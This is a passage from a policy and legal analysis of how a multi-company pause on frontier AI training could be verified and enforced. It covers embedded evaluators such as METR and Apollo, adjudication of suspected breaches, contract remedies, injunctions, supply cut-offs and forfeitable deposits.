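Amodei described embedded evaluators as the "key step" in verifying any commitment to slow down. Their job would include checking whether companies keep their commitments and reporting incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in outside assessors, on different terms.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, 2026. Six METR employees work in the company's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether something belongs in a category. Under earlier terms that gave METR weaker rights, Anthropic could have blocked publication of the Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessment,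 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it made no redactions.

Redaction could make a breach of a pause much harder to prove. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to share publicly, but this information would show whether a company had started a forbidden run. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of the problem. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations,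 so an adjudicator would have good reason to insist on seeing the unredacted evidence.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations. Their tasks are narrower:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
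- METR is examining misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample saved versions of the model and study records from the run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released.
- Goodfire, which analyzes the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

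Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

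Evaluators on these terms could easily miss a secret training run at Firm D. METR's assignment at OpenAI covers one selected run, and a company would be unlikely to select a run it was hiding. If an engineer told Apollo about the run, Apollo could not publish the information unless the company formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo could, however, disclose that the company had declined to confirm something. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include a half-trained model.

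In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay makes sense for a security flaw, but during a pause it would give a company breaking the pause more time to train.

The published terms do not give evaluators a right to report a breach privately to rival companies or the government. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. EconoTimes' account of METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's summary of its own terms at OpenAI describe provisions for publication but mention no right to report privately to rivals or the government. An evaluator could inform them by publishing, but they would see only the unredacted parts.

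A pause agreement could fill the gap with a short notice to the sponsor and the other signatories, confirming that a restricted run is under way and when it began. The company would have no right to redact those facts. The other signatories would not need the model's design or the underlying logs, and withholding these would limit the antitrust risk of sharing sensitive information among competitors.

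The evaluators would need protection from dismissal too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A company planning to break the agreement could dismiss its evaluators first. The agreement could make their removal a breach and require the evaluators to tell the other signatories at once. Anthropic has set December 15 as its target for proposing how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

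### Deciding whether Firm D broke the pause

Suppose that A, B, C and E learn of D's run on day 45 from a leaked message. D denies it. The agreement might then provide for the following steps:

1. Suspicion (day 45): one of the signatories files a complaint with the message attached.
2. Inquiry (by day 47): the adjudicator orders D to preserve its records and asks for its job logs and access to its data centers.
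3. Reply (by day 54): D has a week to produce the records and explain itself. It might claim that the run was maintenance on an existing model.
4. Finding (by day 61): the adjudicator decides whether D broke the agreement, and from what date.
5. Notice (day 61): the adjudicator informs the sponsor and all the signatories.

The procedure is quick by legal standards, but D's lead grows from 45 days to 61 while it runs. It also takes one day longer than the 15-day withdrawal period in FEMA's pandemic agreement, so D could send its withdrawal letter on day 45 and leave on day 60. The drafters should therefore let the adjudicator keep authority over breaches that happened before a company left. They should also let the adjudicator issue an interim order to stop the disputed run and count missing logs as evidence against D.

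Acting on the leak alone would save those 16 days, but D might be innocent. In that case, D would lose working time and perhaps customers, and the others might restart their own training and end the pause over a breach that never happened. A rival could also make accusations to see D's records or escape its own commitment.

Even honest monitoring would produce false alarms. If evaluators check five companies every week for 26 weeks, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. An agreement that let everyone resume training at the first alarm would probably collapse even if no company broke it.

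The right standard of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *F* be the harm from acting against an innocent company and *M* the harm from failing to act against a guilty one. If *p* is the probability that the company broke the pause, acting is worthwhile when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the adjudicator should act once a breach is more likely than not, which is the usual standard in American civil cases. If a false finding would do three times as much harm as a missed breach, the threshold rises to 75%.

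The standard of proof should therefore rise with the consequences. A request for logs does little harm and should need only reasonable suspicion, while a finding that releases the other companies or costs D a large deposit should need much stronger evidence. But a demanding standard lets more breaches go unpunished, so the deposit must be larger to deter them.

The choice of adjudicator affects speed and trust. The evaluators know the facts best, but they might be judging their own accusation. The sponsor has official authority, and section 708 lets the Attorney General inspect records, but D would suspect political motives if the administration disliked D or the pause. A standing panel with technical and legal members is probably better if the signatories choose it before the pause begins, because selecting a panel after an accusation could take longer than the inquiry itself.

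If D announced its run, the panel could skip most of the factual inquiry. It could use the logs to determine in a few days whether the run was still below a computing limit. A counter-accusation against Firm B would need a separate inquiry.

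## Contract remedies among the signatories

If Firm D breaks the pause, A, B, C and E can sue it for breach of contract without any official's permission. If a judge orders D to stop training and it continues, the judge can punish it for contempt. But the court would first have to decide whether the five firms made a contract and whether American courts may enforce it.

### When a pause agreement is a contract

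A contract needs parties who intend to be legally bound, terms definite enough for a court to recognize a breach, and consideration, meaning that each side gives something in return for the other's promise. In a pause, each firm's promise to stop training is consideration for the others' promises. Courts usually accept a duty to give notice before leaving as consideration, so even a 15-day notice period would help if D argued that a firm free to leave whenever it likes has promised nothing.

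Public statements mostly fail these tests. In a passage that Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That states an expectation, not a promise. Trump's description of the White House accord as "morally binding" also suggests that nobody meant to create legal duties.

An informal understanding can violate section 1 of the Sherman Act without the consideration or precise terms that a contract requires, so companies could owe treble damages for an understanding that none of them could enforce against the others. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the subscribers' complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. The complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports.

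### The illegality defense

A signed, detailed agreement would solve those problems, but D would then argue that it is illegal. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), two onion owners had threatened to dump their stock on the futures market unless growers bought much of it. The growers agreed to buy 287 carloads, and both sides promised to keep their onions off the futures market for the rest of the season. One grower bought 50 carloads at $960 each, stopped paying, and argued that the sale was part of an illegal restraint of trade.

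The Court made the grower pay because a completed sale at a fair price was lawful in itself. But it also said that if the promise to hold onions back violated the Sherman Act, no court could enforce it. The grower had counterclaimed that the seller broke that promise, and lost in the lower courts. A suit against D for resuming training would resemble that counterclaim much more than the seller's suit for the price.

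Attaching a payment to the promise doesn't avoid the problem. In *Kaiser Steel Corp. v. Mullins* (1982), a steel company had agreed to pay into a union's welfare funds for each ton of coal it bought from certain outside producers. When the funds sued, the company argued that the clause violated antitrust and labor law. The lower courts ordered payment without deciding whether it did. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the duty to pay "arose from and was measured by" the purchases that the clause discouraged. A clause charging a set amount for each day of forbidden training would tie payment to the restricted conduct in the same way.

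The funds also argued that the contract had expired, so enforcing it could no longer harm competition. The Court answered that an illegal promise does not become enforceable when its term ends. A, B, C and E therefore couldn't wait until the six months ended and then sue for the money. They also couldn't rely on having kept their own side of the bargain. In *Steel v. Drummond* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a party may plead illegality after benefiting from the other side's performance, though it would void a contract on public policy grounds only in clear cases.

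Choosing the contract law of a more favorable state would not help, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Sola Electric v. Jefferson Electric* (1942) that state rules cannot override a federal prohibition.

Each firm can still stop training on its own. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that the subscribers suing the AI companies accept this but object to the companies agreeing to stop together. The Court made a similar distinction in *Kaiser Steel* when it noted that the onion traders could each have withheld their stock on their own. D could use the same distinction to escape the contract.

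### What approval adds to the contract

Approval under section 708 could remove most of this illegality defense. Courts refuse to enforce an illegal restraint because enforcing it would mean ordering conduct that the Sherman Act forbids. If Congress has protected that conduct, courts have much less reason to refuse. This is probably how approval helps enforcement most, since it may let A, B, C and E use contract remedies.

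D could reply that subsection (j), as printed in the U.S. Code, provides a defense to actions "brought under the antitrust laws", and that a suit for breach of contract is not one. On D's reading, nobody could win antitrust damages over an approved pause, but the pause would still be an illegal restraint that a court had to refuse to enforce. D could add that Congress was planning for volunteers who could leave, so it had no need to make their promises enforceable. A court would probably reject D's reading because it would leave companies unable to rely on an agreement that the government had certified as necessary for the national defense. But the question appears to be untested, and if Congress passed an exemption, it could settle the question there in one sentence.

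Even on the favorable reading, A, B, C and E could lose their contract claim as well as their protection against subscribers if officials supervise poorly.

A business review letter from the Justice Department would help the firms less, because a judge ruling on D's defense need not follow it. The firms would have to show that the pause was lawful under ordinary antitrust law. One position the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put to its contributors was that existing antitrust principles can recognize genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation without an exemption. A court might take that view of this pause, but its ruling could take years, and D would be training in the meantime.

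### A private promise not to leave

The contract claim is worth little if D can end its obligations with a letter, and part 332, FEMA's rule for section 708 agreements, allows that. The obvious response is for the five signatories to promise one another that none of them will leave the agreement for six months.

If the signatories put the promise in the approved agreement, part 332 will probably void it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, courts must also read the part's required provisions into every agreement, so signatories would keep the right to withdraw even if the agreement left out the withdrawal clause.

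If the signatories put the promise in a separate contract, the voiding rule does not obviously apply, because it covers provisions "of a voluntary agreement". But no official would have approved that contract, so the antitrust defense probably would not cover it. It would be a private agreement among competitors not to resume competing, which is the kind of promise that is unenforceable under *Kelly*. D would argue that the promise is void if it is in the voluntary agreement and illegal if it is in a separate contract, and would have a good chance of winning.

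An exit fee is a possible compromise. D could still leave but would have to compensate the others for costs they incurred because it joined, such as penalties for cancelling their own computing contracts. A modest fee seems consistent with a right to withdraw, but a $10 billion fee would abolish that right in practice, and a court would probably treat it that way.

Part 332 applies only to section 708 agreements, so if Congress passed the Schiff–Banks bill, companies pausing under it could promise to stay in the pause for a fixed term. That may make the bill more useful than section 708 for contract enforcement, even though it involves less official supervision.

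### Damages

A court awarding contract damages tries to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. If D had kept its promise, all five firms would have restarted together at the end of the pause. The others' loss is therefore the business D wins from them by restarting early.

On day 45 this loss hasn't happened yet, because D has no finished model and no customer has left. To calculate lost profits, an expert would have to predict when D would have finished without cheating, how good each rival's model would have been, and how long customers would have stayed. Courts require lost profits to be proved with reasonable certainty, and they are especially wary of claims for profits from businesses that never opened. In *Kenford v. County of Erie* (1986), New York's highest court refused to award 20 years of lost profits from managing a domed stadium that the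 county had failed to build, even though the plaintiffs presented extensive expert evidence.

A, B, C and E could instead claim what they spent in reliance on D's promise, chiefly the cost of computers standing idle. Suppose that each has 100,000 idle chips costing $2 an hour. That is $4.8 million a day for each firm and $19.2 million for the four. The total depends on how D leaves, assuming the 15-day notice period:

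| D's conduct | Days in breach | Cost of idle chips at the other four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Gives notice and waits 15 days | 0 | No claim |
| Announces the run and gives notice on day 0 | 15 | $288 million |
| Trains secretly, then gives notice on day 45 | 60 | $1.15 billion |

These figures are generous. The firms could use many of the chips to serve existing customers, and D would argue that the chips would have stayed idle anyway because of the firms' promises to one another. Even so, the largest figure is less than an eighth of the $10 billion D expects to gain.

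Courts occasionally take away a defendant's profit from a breach. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), Nebraska had used more river water than an interstate compact allowed. The water was worth more to Nebraska's farmers than to those in Kansas, so Nebraska could have paid for Kansas's loss and still profited. The Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to pay $3.7 million for the loss and $1.8 million of its gain. Nebraska's position was almost exactly D's. But the Court was deciding a dispute between states under a compact that Congress had approved, it took only part of the gain, and judges rarely grant this remedy in commercial cases. A well-drafted pause agreement would provide for this remedy expressly.

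If D trained in secret, its false assurances could also support a claim for fraud, for which juries can award punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and that the limit may be one to one when the compensation is already large. The other signatories relied on D's assurances for 45 days, at a cost of $864 million. With punitive damages, the total would be about $1.7 billion at one to one and $8.6 billion at nine to one, though a rational D might still take the risk.

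None of these awards would account for the danger to the public. If the pause exists because the next models could help someone release a pathogen, the main risk from D's training run falls on people who are not parties to the agreement. Courts generally treat the public as an incidental beneficiary of a contract, with no right to sue under it, and the four firms cannot collect damages on the public's behalf.

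### Sums fixed in advance

The firms could avoid much of the argument about losses by agreeing on liquidated damages, a sum that D must pay if it breaks the pause. Section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that many courts follow, allows only an amount that is reasonable in light of the "anticipated or actual loss" and the difficulty of proving it (as reproduced by Trans-Lex). An unreasonably large sum is a penalty, and courts will not enforce it.

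New York applies a similar test. According to a decision quoted in Alexi's *Are liquidated damages clauses enforceable in New York*, the agreed sum must be in reasonable proportion to the probable loss, and the actual loss must be hard to estimate. A court judges both conditions as of the day the parties signed. The second condition suits a pause well, because few commercial losses are harder to estimate than the loss from falling behind in AI.

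The first condition is hard to meet because the sum has to match what D gains in order to deter D, while the penalty rule ties it to what the others lose. If the others could reasonably have expected to lose $3 billion between them, a $3 billion clause would probably survive, but a $10 billion clause would be at risk of being struck down. The plaintiffs would then have to prove their actual losses, which brings back the problem of the idle chips.

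The drafters' best argument is that D's gain would largely be money the other signatories lose. If D would earn $10 billion by taking customers from its rivals, then $10 billion is a fair forecast of the harm to them. This argument works only for the part of the gain that comes at the rivals' expense. D might also gain from entirely new customers or a higher share price.

A daily rate is safer than a flat sum because it rises with the length of the breach. At $50 million a day, a 60-day breach would cost $3 billion. The firms should also be careful what they say while negotiating, because officials keep verbatim transcripts of the meetings that develop a section 708 agreement. If somebody says the sum has to be large enough to hurt, D's lawyers will quote it.

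The choice of state law matters too. Daily Journal's *Liquidated damages clauses* describes a California case in which the court reasoned that sellers who resell a house for more than the original price have lost nothing, so a nonrefundable deposit would be a penalty. If A, B, C and E restarted quickly and overtook D, D could likewise argue that they had lost nothing. Government approval doesn't block this argument, because section 708 does not suspend the penalty rule. Money that D hands over before the pause begins could also be challenged as a penalty, and it raises separate questions about collection.

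### Court orders to stop training

The other firms would much rather stop D's run than seek damages afterwards. They can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would last until trial. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), plaintiffs in federal court must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order is in the public interest. If they win at trial, they can ask for a permanent injunction or for specific performance, an order to carry out the contract. They must show that money would be an inadequate remedy to get either one.

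A loss that nobody can measure is hard to repair with money, so the uncertainty that weakens a claim for damages strengthens the case for an injunction. Judges also find it easier to forbid an action than to supervise a complicated performance, and a pause mostly forbids actions. A liquidated damages clause does not rule out an injunction, but the drafters should state that a company that pays must still stop. Otherwise D could announce its training run, offer the agreed sum, and argue that it had bought the right to train.

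Government approval would help show that stopping D is in the public interest. Without it, a judge would have to decide whether the country is better off with D training or idle, and might reasonably hesitate to do so on a few days' evidence. Under section 708, the sponsor has already certified that the agreement is necessary for the national defense. That certification would no longer help if the administration told the court it had changed its mind.

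Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a private plaintiff in federal court must also post security to cover D's losses if the order proves wrongful. The judge sets the amount. D would cite its expected $10 billion, which would require $2.5 billion from each of the four. A judge might well set a much lower amount for a short order, but a firm unsure of its evidence would still hesitate to seek one. The signatories could agree on a cap in advance, although it would not bind the judge.

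A judge may issue a temporary restraining order within hours or a few days of a request, and without a hearing for D if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. An order issued without notice to D lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if D consents. A contested preliminary injunction usually takes weeks or months. A court that moves fast can schedule a full trial within a few months. When Twitter sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery in July 2022 to make Elon Musk complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled the trial for 97 days later.

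Suppose A, B, C and E learn of D's secret run on day 45, sue on day 47 and get a restraining order on day 50. D sent its withdrawal letter on day 45, so its duty to pause ends on day 60, and the order can enforce the pause for ten days. If the others wait for the panel's finding on day 61, D's duty to pause will already have ended. If D instead announced its run and gave notice on day 0, they might win an order by day 5, which would also give them ten days of enforced pause. If D gave notice and waited for its duty to end before starting the run, a court would have nothing to enforce.

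They could ask for a broader order that takes away D's head start. Some courts extend an employee's promise not to compete by the time the employee spent violating it. By analogy, a judge might bar D from training for another 60 days, or make it hand its half-trained model to a neutral custodian for that long. Custody looks more promising, because it applies to the model the breach produced and doesn't extend a duty that D has lawfully ended. The agreement should name this remedy, since a judge is unlikely to devise it within a week.

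### Expedited arbitration

Arbitration would let the firms keep the evidence private and choose arbitrators who understand training runs. The panel that decides whether a firm broke the pause could also decide the remedy, so no one would have to prove the breach twice.

Standard emergency arbitration is quick but may be too slow for this case. The International Chamber of Commerce normally appoints an emergency arbitrator within two days, and the arbitrator then has 15 days from receiving the file to issue an order. If the others filed on day 47, the order could come as late as day 64, after D had left. The signatories could write a faster procedure, with a panel on call and an interim decision within 72 hours, which would produce an order by day 50, about as fast as a court.

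An arbitrator cannot punish D for contempt, so if D ignored the order, the others would have to ask a court to confirm it. Courts have little power to review an arbitrator's reasoning, which helps the winning side, but they may still refuse to enforce an award that violates public policy. The Supreme Court allowed arbitrators to decide antitrust claims in *Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth* (1985) partly because judges would be able to look at the award afterwards. D could therefore lose its illegality argument in arbitration and raise it again in court.

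### Releasing the other signatories

A, B, C and E might prefer to restart their own training. In contract law, a serious breach by one side generally releases the other from performing. This rule is harder to apply with five parties, because A made its promise to B, C and E as well as to D, and those three have kept theirs. A court would probably ask whether everyone understood D's participation to be a condition of the whole agreement. Anthropic's statement about pausing if other leading developers did so suggests that companies would see it as one, but the drafters should state this explicitly.

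D could announce its run and use the same doctrine to justify it, claiming that Firm B broke the terms first and so released D. The agreement could reduce this risk by releasing signatories only after the panel has found a breach.

Release costs nothing and requires no judge. It also directly reduces D's gain, because D is no longer the only one training. But it ends the pause the contract was meant to protect. If the signatories paused because they believed these runs were dangerous, release would allow five dangerous runs instead of one. A signatory that regretted joining might welcome D's breach, or look hard for evidence of one.

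A limited release would do less damage. The agreement could let each of the others do as much training computation as D did in breach, after which all five would stop again. This would cancel most of D's lead while keeping a pause in place. It would work only if D also stopped, so the others would still need an injunction or some practical way to stop D.

The signatories would have to follow federal meeting rules when arranging any response. Part 332 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the sponsor to call or approve in advance any meeting where participants make decisions about carrying out the agreement, and a federal employee must attend. It also requires public notice, which can follow within ten days if the sponsor limits attendance. A private call among the four chief executives on day 45 would break those rules and could endanger their antitrust defense. They would not need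 a call if the approved terms included an automatic release.

### Withholding chips, cloud services and data

The other signatories could slow a violator's training run without a court order by refusing to supply it with computing power. Suppose the violator rents 60% of its chips from one signatory and has 90 days of training left. If that signatory cuts it off and it finds no replacement, its remaining chips would take 225 days to do the same work. The sanction would have very little effect on a developer that owns all its data centers.

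A joint refusal to deal with a competitor is a group boycott, and it may violate the Sherman Act even when the target has behaved badly. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and set up their own tribunals to enforce the rule. The Supreme Court held that the boycott would be unlawful even if the copying were illegal. By that reasoning, D's breach would not entitle its rivals to punish it together.

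Courts no longer condemn every boycott automatically. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) reserved this per se treatment mainly for groups with market power or control over something that competitors need. Leading AI developers acting with a major chip supplier would fit that description fairly well. The U.S. Supreme Court noted claims that the coal clause in *Kaiser Steel* was a group boycott, even though the clause only charged companies for dealing with outsiders rather than forbidding them to do so.

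The approved agreement would therefore need to specify who stops supplying what, on whose finding, and for how long. But a boycott clause would make it harder to obtain the required finding from the Attorney General. The FTC describes section 708 agreements as "aimed at solving production and distribution problems", and cutting off a competitor's supplies is a very different purpose. The Attorney General might accept a short suspension of computing power for the forbidden run more readily than a ban on all dealings with D.

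Chip makers and cloud providers should also join the agreement, since the antitrust defense is less certain for a supplier that never signed. Each supply contract also needs a clause allowing suspension, or D could sue the supplier for breach. The contract defense in section 708 might cover such a suspension, but only for action taken during an emergency. *Kelly* would help A collect for computing power that D had already used, but it would not help a supplier keep D's money while withholding the chips.

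Cutting off supply is best suited to D's secret run, because the panel can identify a breach and the supplier can act the same day. If D had instead withdrawn by giving notice, it would have broken no promise, and it could argue that the others were punishing it for using its right to leave. A supplier acting entirely alone has more freedom, since American law generally lets a company choose its customers. But if A stopped supplying D just after speaking to B, C and E, a jury might not believe that A had acted alone.

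## Deposits and benefits a defector would forfeit

If Firm D breaks the pause, A, B, C and E may spend years trying to collect damages. They could avoid much of that trouble if every signatory deposited money with a neutral bank before the pause began. If the panel then found D in breach, it would tell the bank to pay D's deposit to someone else. The government can create a similar stake by giving companies contracts or other benefits only while they take part in the agreement. Shipping lines have long experience with both arrangements, some of it under agreements with antitrust immunity.

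### How a deposit differs from a lawsuit

Rulers once sent relatives to live at a rival's court as security for a treaty. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that companies exchange "hostages" too, in the form of assets they would lose by abandoning a deal. He distinguished credible commitments, which are reciprocal and safeguard a relationship, from credible threats, which one party makes to get ahead of a rival. Deposits under a pause would be commitments, since each signatory would post one in return for the others doing the same.

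A deposit reduces D's profit from cheating and provides money to compensate the others if D cheats anyway. How strongly a company objects to a large deposit also gives the others evidence of its intentions before the pause starts. A company that means to keep its word expects to get its money back, so it should object much less than one already planning a secret run.

To recover damages, A, B, C and E must prove their losses in court and then collect from D. If D has posted a deposit, D is the one that must go to court to get its money back, so delay hurts D. A deposit might be useful even if a court ruled the pause illegal. The four firms could not sue D for breaking an illegal promise, but American courts often refuse to help either party to an illegal bargain, so D might be unable to sue for its deposit either. But D would probably invoke an exception for parties that abandon an illegal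 scheme early, and a cautious bank holding the deposit might hand it to a court and wait for a ruling.

The penalty rule still limits the size of a forfeiture. The approved agreement should include the deposit's terms so that the antitrust defense covers them.

### The minimum deposit

Let *G* be D's gain from defecting, *p* the chance that somebody catches D and proves the breach, and *k* the share of the gain that D keeps when caught. Let *S* be D's other losses when caught, such as cancelled contracts, and *X* the deposit. If nobody catches D, it gains *G*. If somebody does, it ends up with *kG* − *X* − *S*. Its expected profit is therefore

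(1 − *p*)*G* + *p*(*kG* − *X* − *S*).

Defection does not pay when this is zero or less, which is the same as

*p*(*X* + *S*) ≥ *G*(1 − *p*(1 − *k*)).

The left side is the expected penalty and the right side is the expected gain. Solving for the smallest deposit that deters D gives *X* = *G*(1/*p* − 1 + *k*) − *S*. With D's $10 billion gain and no other losses, the minimum deposits are:

| Chance of catching D and proving the breach | D keeps none of the gain | D keeps half | D keeps all of it |
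|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% | $40 billion | $45 billion | $50 billion |

The drafters can lower these amounts by taking away more of D's gain or by improving detection. If a neutral custodian held D's half-trained model long enough to cancel D's lead, and this reduced the share of the gain D keeps from half to nothing, the minimum deposit would fall by $5 billion, whatever the chance of proof. Better detection lowers the deposit most when detection is poor. Raising the chance of proof from 20% to 50% lowers it by $30 billion, while raising the chance from 50% to 80% lowers it by $7.5 billion. Embedded evaluators would supply much of the proof, so giving them better access could reduce the deposit by several billion dollars.

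Tying up $7.5 billion for six months at 5% a year costs $187.5 million. If the bank invested the money at 4% for D's benefit, the net cost would be $37.5 million. The higher figure equals about 39 days of the idle-chip costs assumed earlier for each firm, so a company that can afford to pause could probably cover the interest too.

A $7.5 billion deposit would be harder for some companies to fund than for others. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025 and ended the year with about $127 billion in cash and marketable securities. The deposit would have equaled about a week of that revenue, or 6% of the cash and securities. OpenAI put its annualized revenue at just over $20 billion at the end of 2025, so the same deposit would have taken more than four months' revenue while the company was also spending heavily. OpenAI has grown since, but an equal deposit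 would still favor companies with large existing businesses. Setting deposits by revenue would be easier on smaller developers but could deter them too little, because a small company may gain as much as a large one from finishing first.

A deposit also puts honest signatories at risk. If the panel has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a company in breach, the company's expected loss on a $7.5 billion deposit is $75 million. Some companies might refuse to join for that reason, even if they did not intend to cheat.

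### Where the calculation breaks down

The real prize may be far larger than $10 billion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that investors' expectations about AI underlie roughly 40% of the stock market. If finishing first were worth $1 trillion, a violation had an 80% chance of being proven, and a company kept half the gain even then, the minimum deposit would be $750 billion, which no developer could post. Executives who thought the winner would dominate the economy might not care about losing any sum they could post today. Deposits are therefore better at deterring a company that wants a few months' commercial advantage than one that believes it is about to win permanently.

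The formula also assumes that D loses nothing by complying, which may be false if D fears that a rival has already cheated. According to Axios, employees who signed a petition for slower development acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone. Suppose D sees a 20% chance that a rival is already training in secret, and expects to lose $10 billion by staying idle in that case. Complying then costs D an expected $2 billion, and the minimum deposit rises from $7.5 billion to $10 billion. Deposits from rivals should reduce D's fear that they will cheat, which is a reason to require one from every company before any of them stops work.

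Limited liability weakens every penalty imposed after a violation, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. A deposit avoids most of this problem because the company pays it in advance, but it deters less when the company is running out of money. If D expects to fail unless its next model succeeds, its owners have little to lose by risking the deposit, which would go to creditors if D failed. Once D was bankrupt, the creditors could also delay the forfeiture by claiming the cash.

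Somebody must also be willing to declare the forfeiture. An official might hesitate to take $7.5 billion from a leading American company, especially one that supplies the military. If the holder acted on only half of the proven breaches, the effective chance of punishment would fall from 80% to 40%, and the minimum deposit would rise to $20 billion. A deposit that large could make the official even more reluctant. The agreement should therefore give the holder no discretion and require payment as soon as the panel signs a finding.

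### Cash, letters of credit, surety bonds and shares

Cash in escrow is the simplest form of deposit. A neutral bank holds the money and pays it out when it receives the panel's finding. The signatory can't use the money in the meantime, which matters most to a young company that needs cash for chips.

With a standby letter of credit, a bank promises to pay from its own funds when someone presents a specified document. It then recovers the money from its customer. The bank checks the document and does not investigate the breach. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that American states have adopted, the bank has at most seven business days to pay or refuse. A court can block payment only in narrow circumstances, chiefly forgery or serious fraud. D's bankruptcy would normally not stop the bank from paying. At an assumed fee of 1% a year, a $7.5 billion letter would cost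 D $37.5 million for six months. National banks generally may not lend more than 15% of their capital to one borrower without extra collateral, so a single issuer would need about $50 billion in capital. Few banks have that much, but several could share the letter.

A surety bond is a guarantee from a specialist company, called the surety. The surety usually investigates a claim before paying and can raise many of D's own defenses, including that the pause was illegal. That would bring back much of the delay that a deposit is meant to avoid. But the surety wants to avoid paying, so it would have a reason to examine D's controls before guaranteeing D's conduct.

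D could instead deposit its own shares. If D were worth $500 billion, 1.5% of its stock would make a $7.5 billion deposit, and if breaking the pause doubled D's value, the forfeited stock would be worth $15 billion. Because the deposit would grow with D's value, shares partly solve the problem that nobody can estimate in advance how much D would gain by breaking the pause. But a private company's shares are hard to value and sell. Forfeited shares should not go to D's rivals, because owning part of D would give those rivals an interest in its success and could raise antitrust problems.

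An agreement can let companies choose among several forms of security. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) let ship operators use insurance, surety bonds, self-insurance, guaranties or escrow accounts to show that they could pay compensation for deaths. A pause agreement should not accept self-insurance, because it would leave the money with the signatory. A letter of credit seems best for companies with good credit, and escrowed cash for the others.

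### Who should receive the money

Paying D's deposit to A, B, C and E would compensate them and make them less afraid of staying idle while D cheated. But each would receive almost $1.9 billion of a $7.5 billion deposit, which would give them a strong incentive to accuse D on weak evidence. Williamson saw the same danger with hostages, since a holder that values the hostage may find a pretext to keep it. A good hostage is therefore one that the giver values highly but that is worth little to the holder.

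If a forfeited deposit went to the U.S. Treasury, rivals would have less to gain from a false accusation, but the government, which supervises the agreement, would have more to gain. The panel and the evaluators should receive none of the money.

It is probably best to split the forfeited money between the rival firms and the public. In the longest breach considered earlier, 60 days, the four rivals' idle chips cost them $1.15 billion. They could recover their proven costs up to that amount, and the remaining $6.35 billion could go to an independent fund for defenses against the dangers that led to the pause. But the more money goes to the public, the harder it becomes to defend the forfeiture as a reasonable estimate of the rivals' loss. Congress could resolve this problem by authorizing the forfeiture by statute.

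### How shipping lines policed one another

Shipping conferences are groups of shipping lines that set prices, and sometimes divide traffic, on a particular route. Sagers notes in *The Demise of Regulation in Ocean Shipping* that ocean liner companies have been exempt from antitrust law for almost all of their 140-year history. Their agreements are therefore among the best evidence of how well competitors can hold one another to a lawful restraint.

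Before the First World War, British law did not prohibit agreements among the Atlantic passenger lines, but it did not enforce them either. Deltas and Sicotte (2016), in *Cartel Organization, Price Discrimination, and Selection of Transatlantic Migrants*, studied the agreements of 1899 to 1911, using records from an American antitrust case. When the lines shared out passengers in steerage, the cheapest class, they nearly always had to post performance bonds, and a line with a larger share posted a larger bond.

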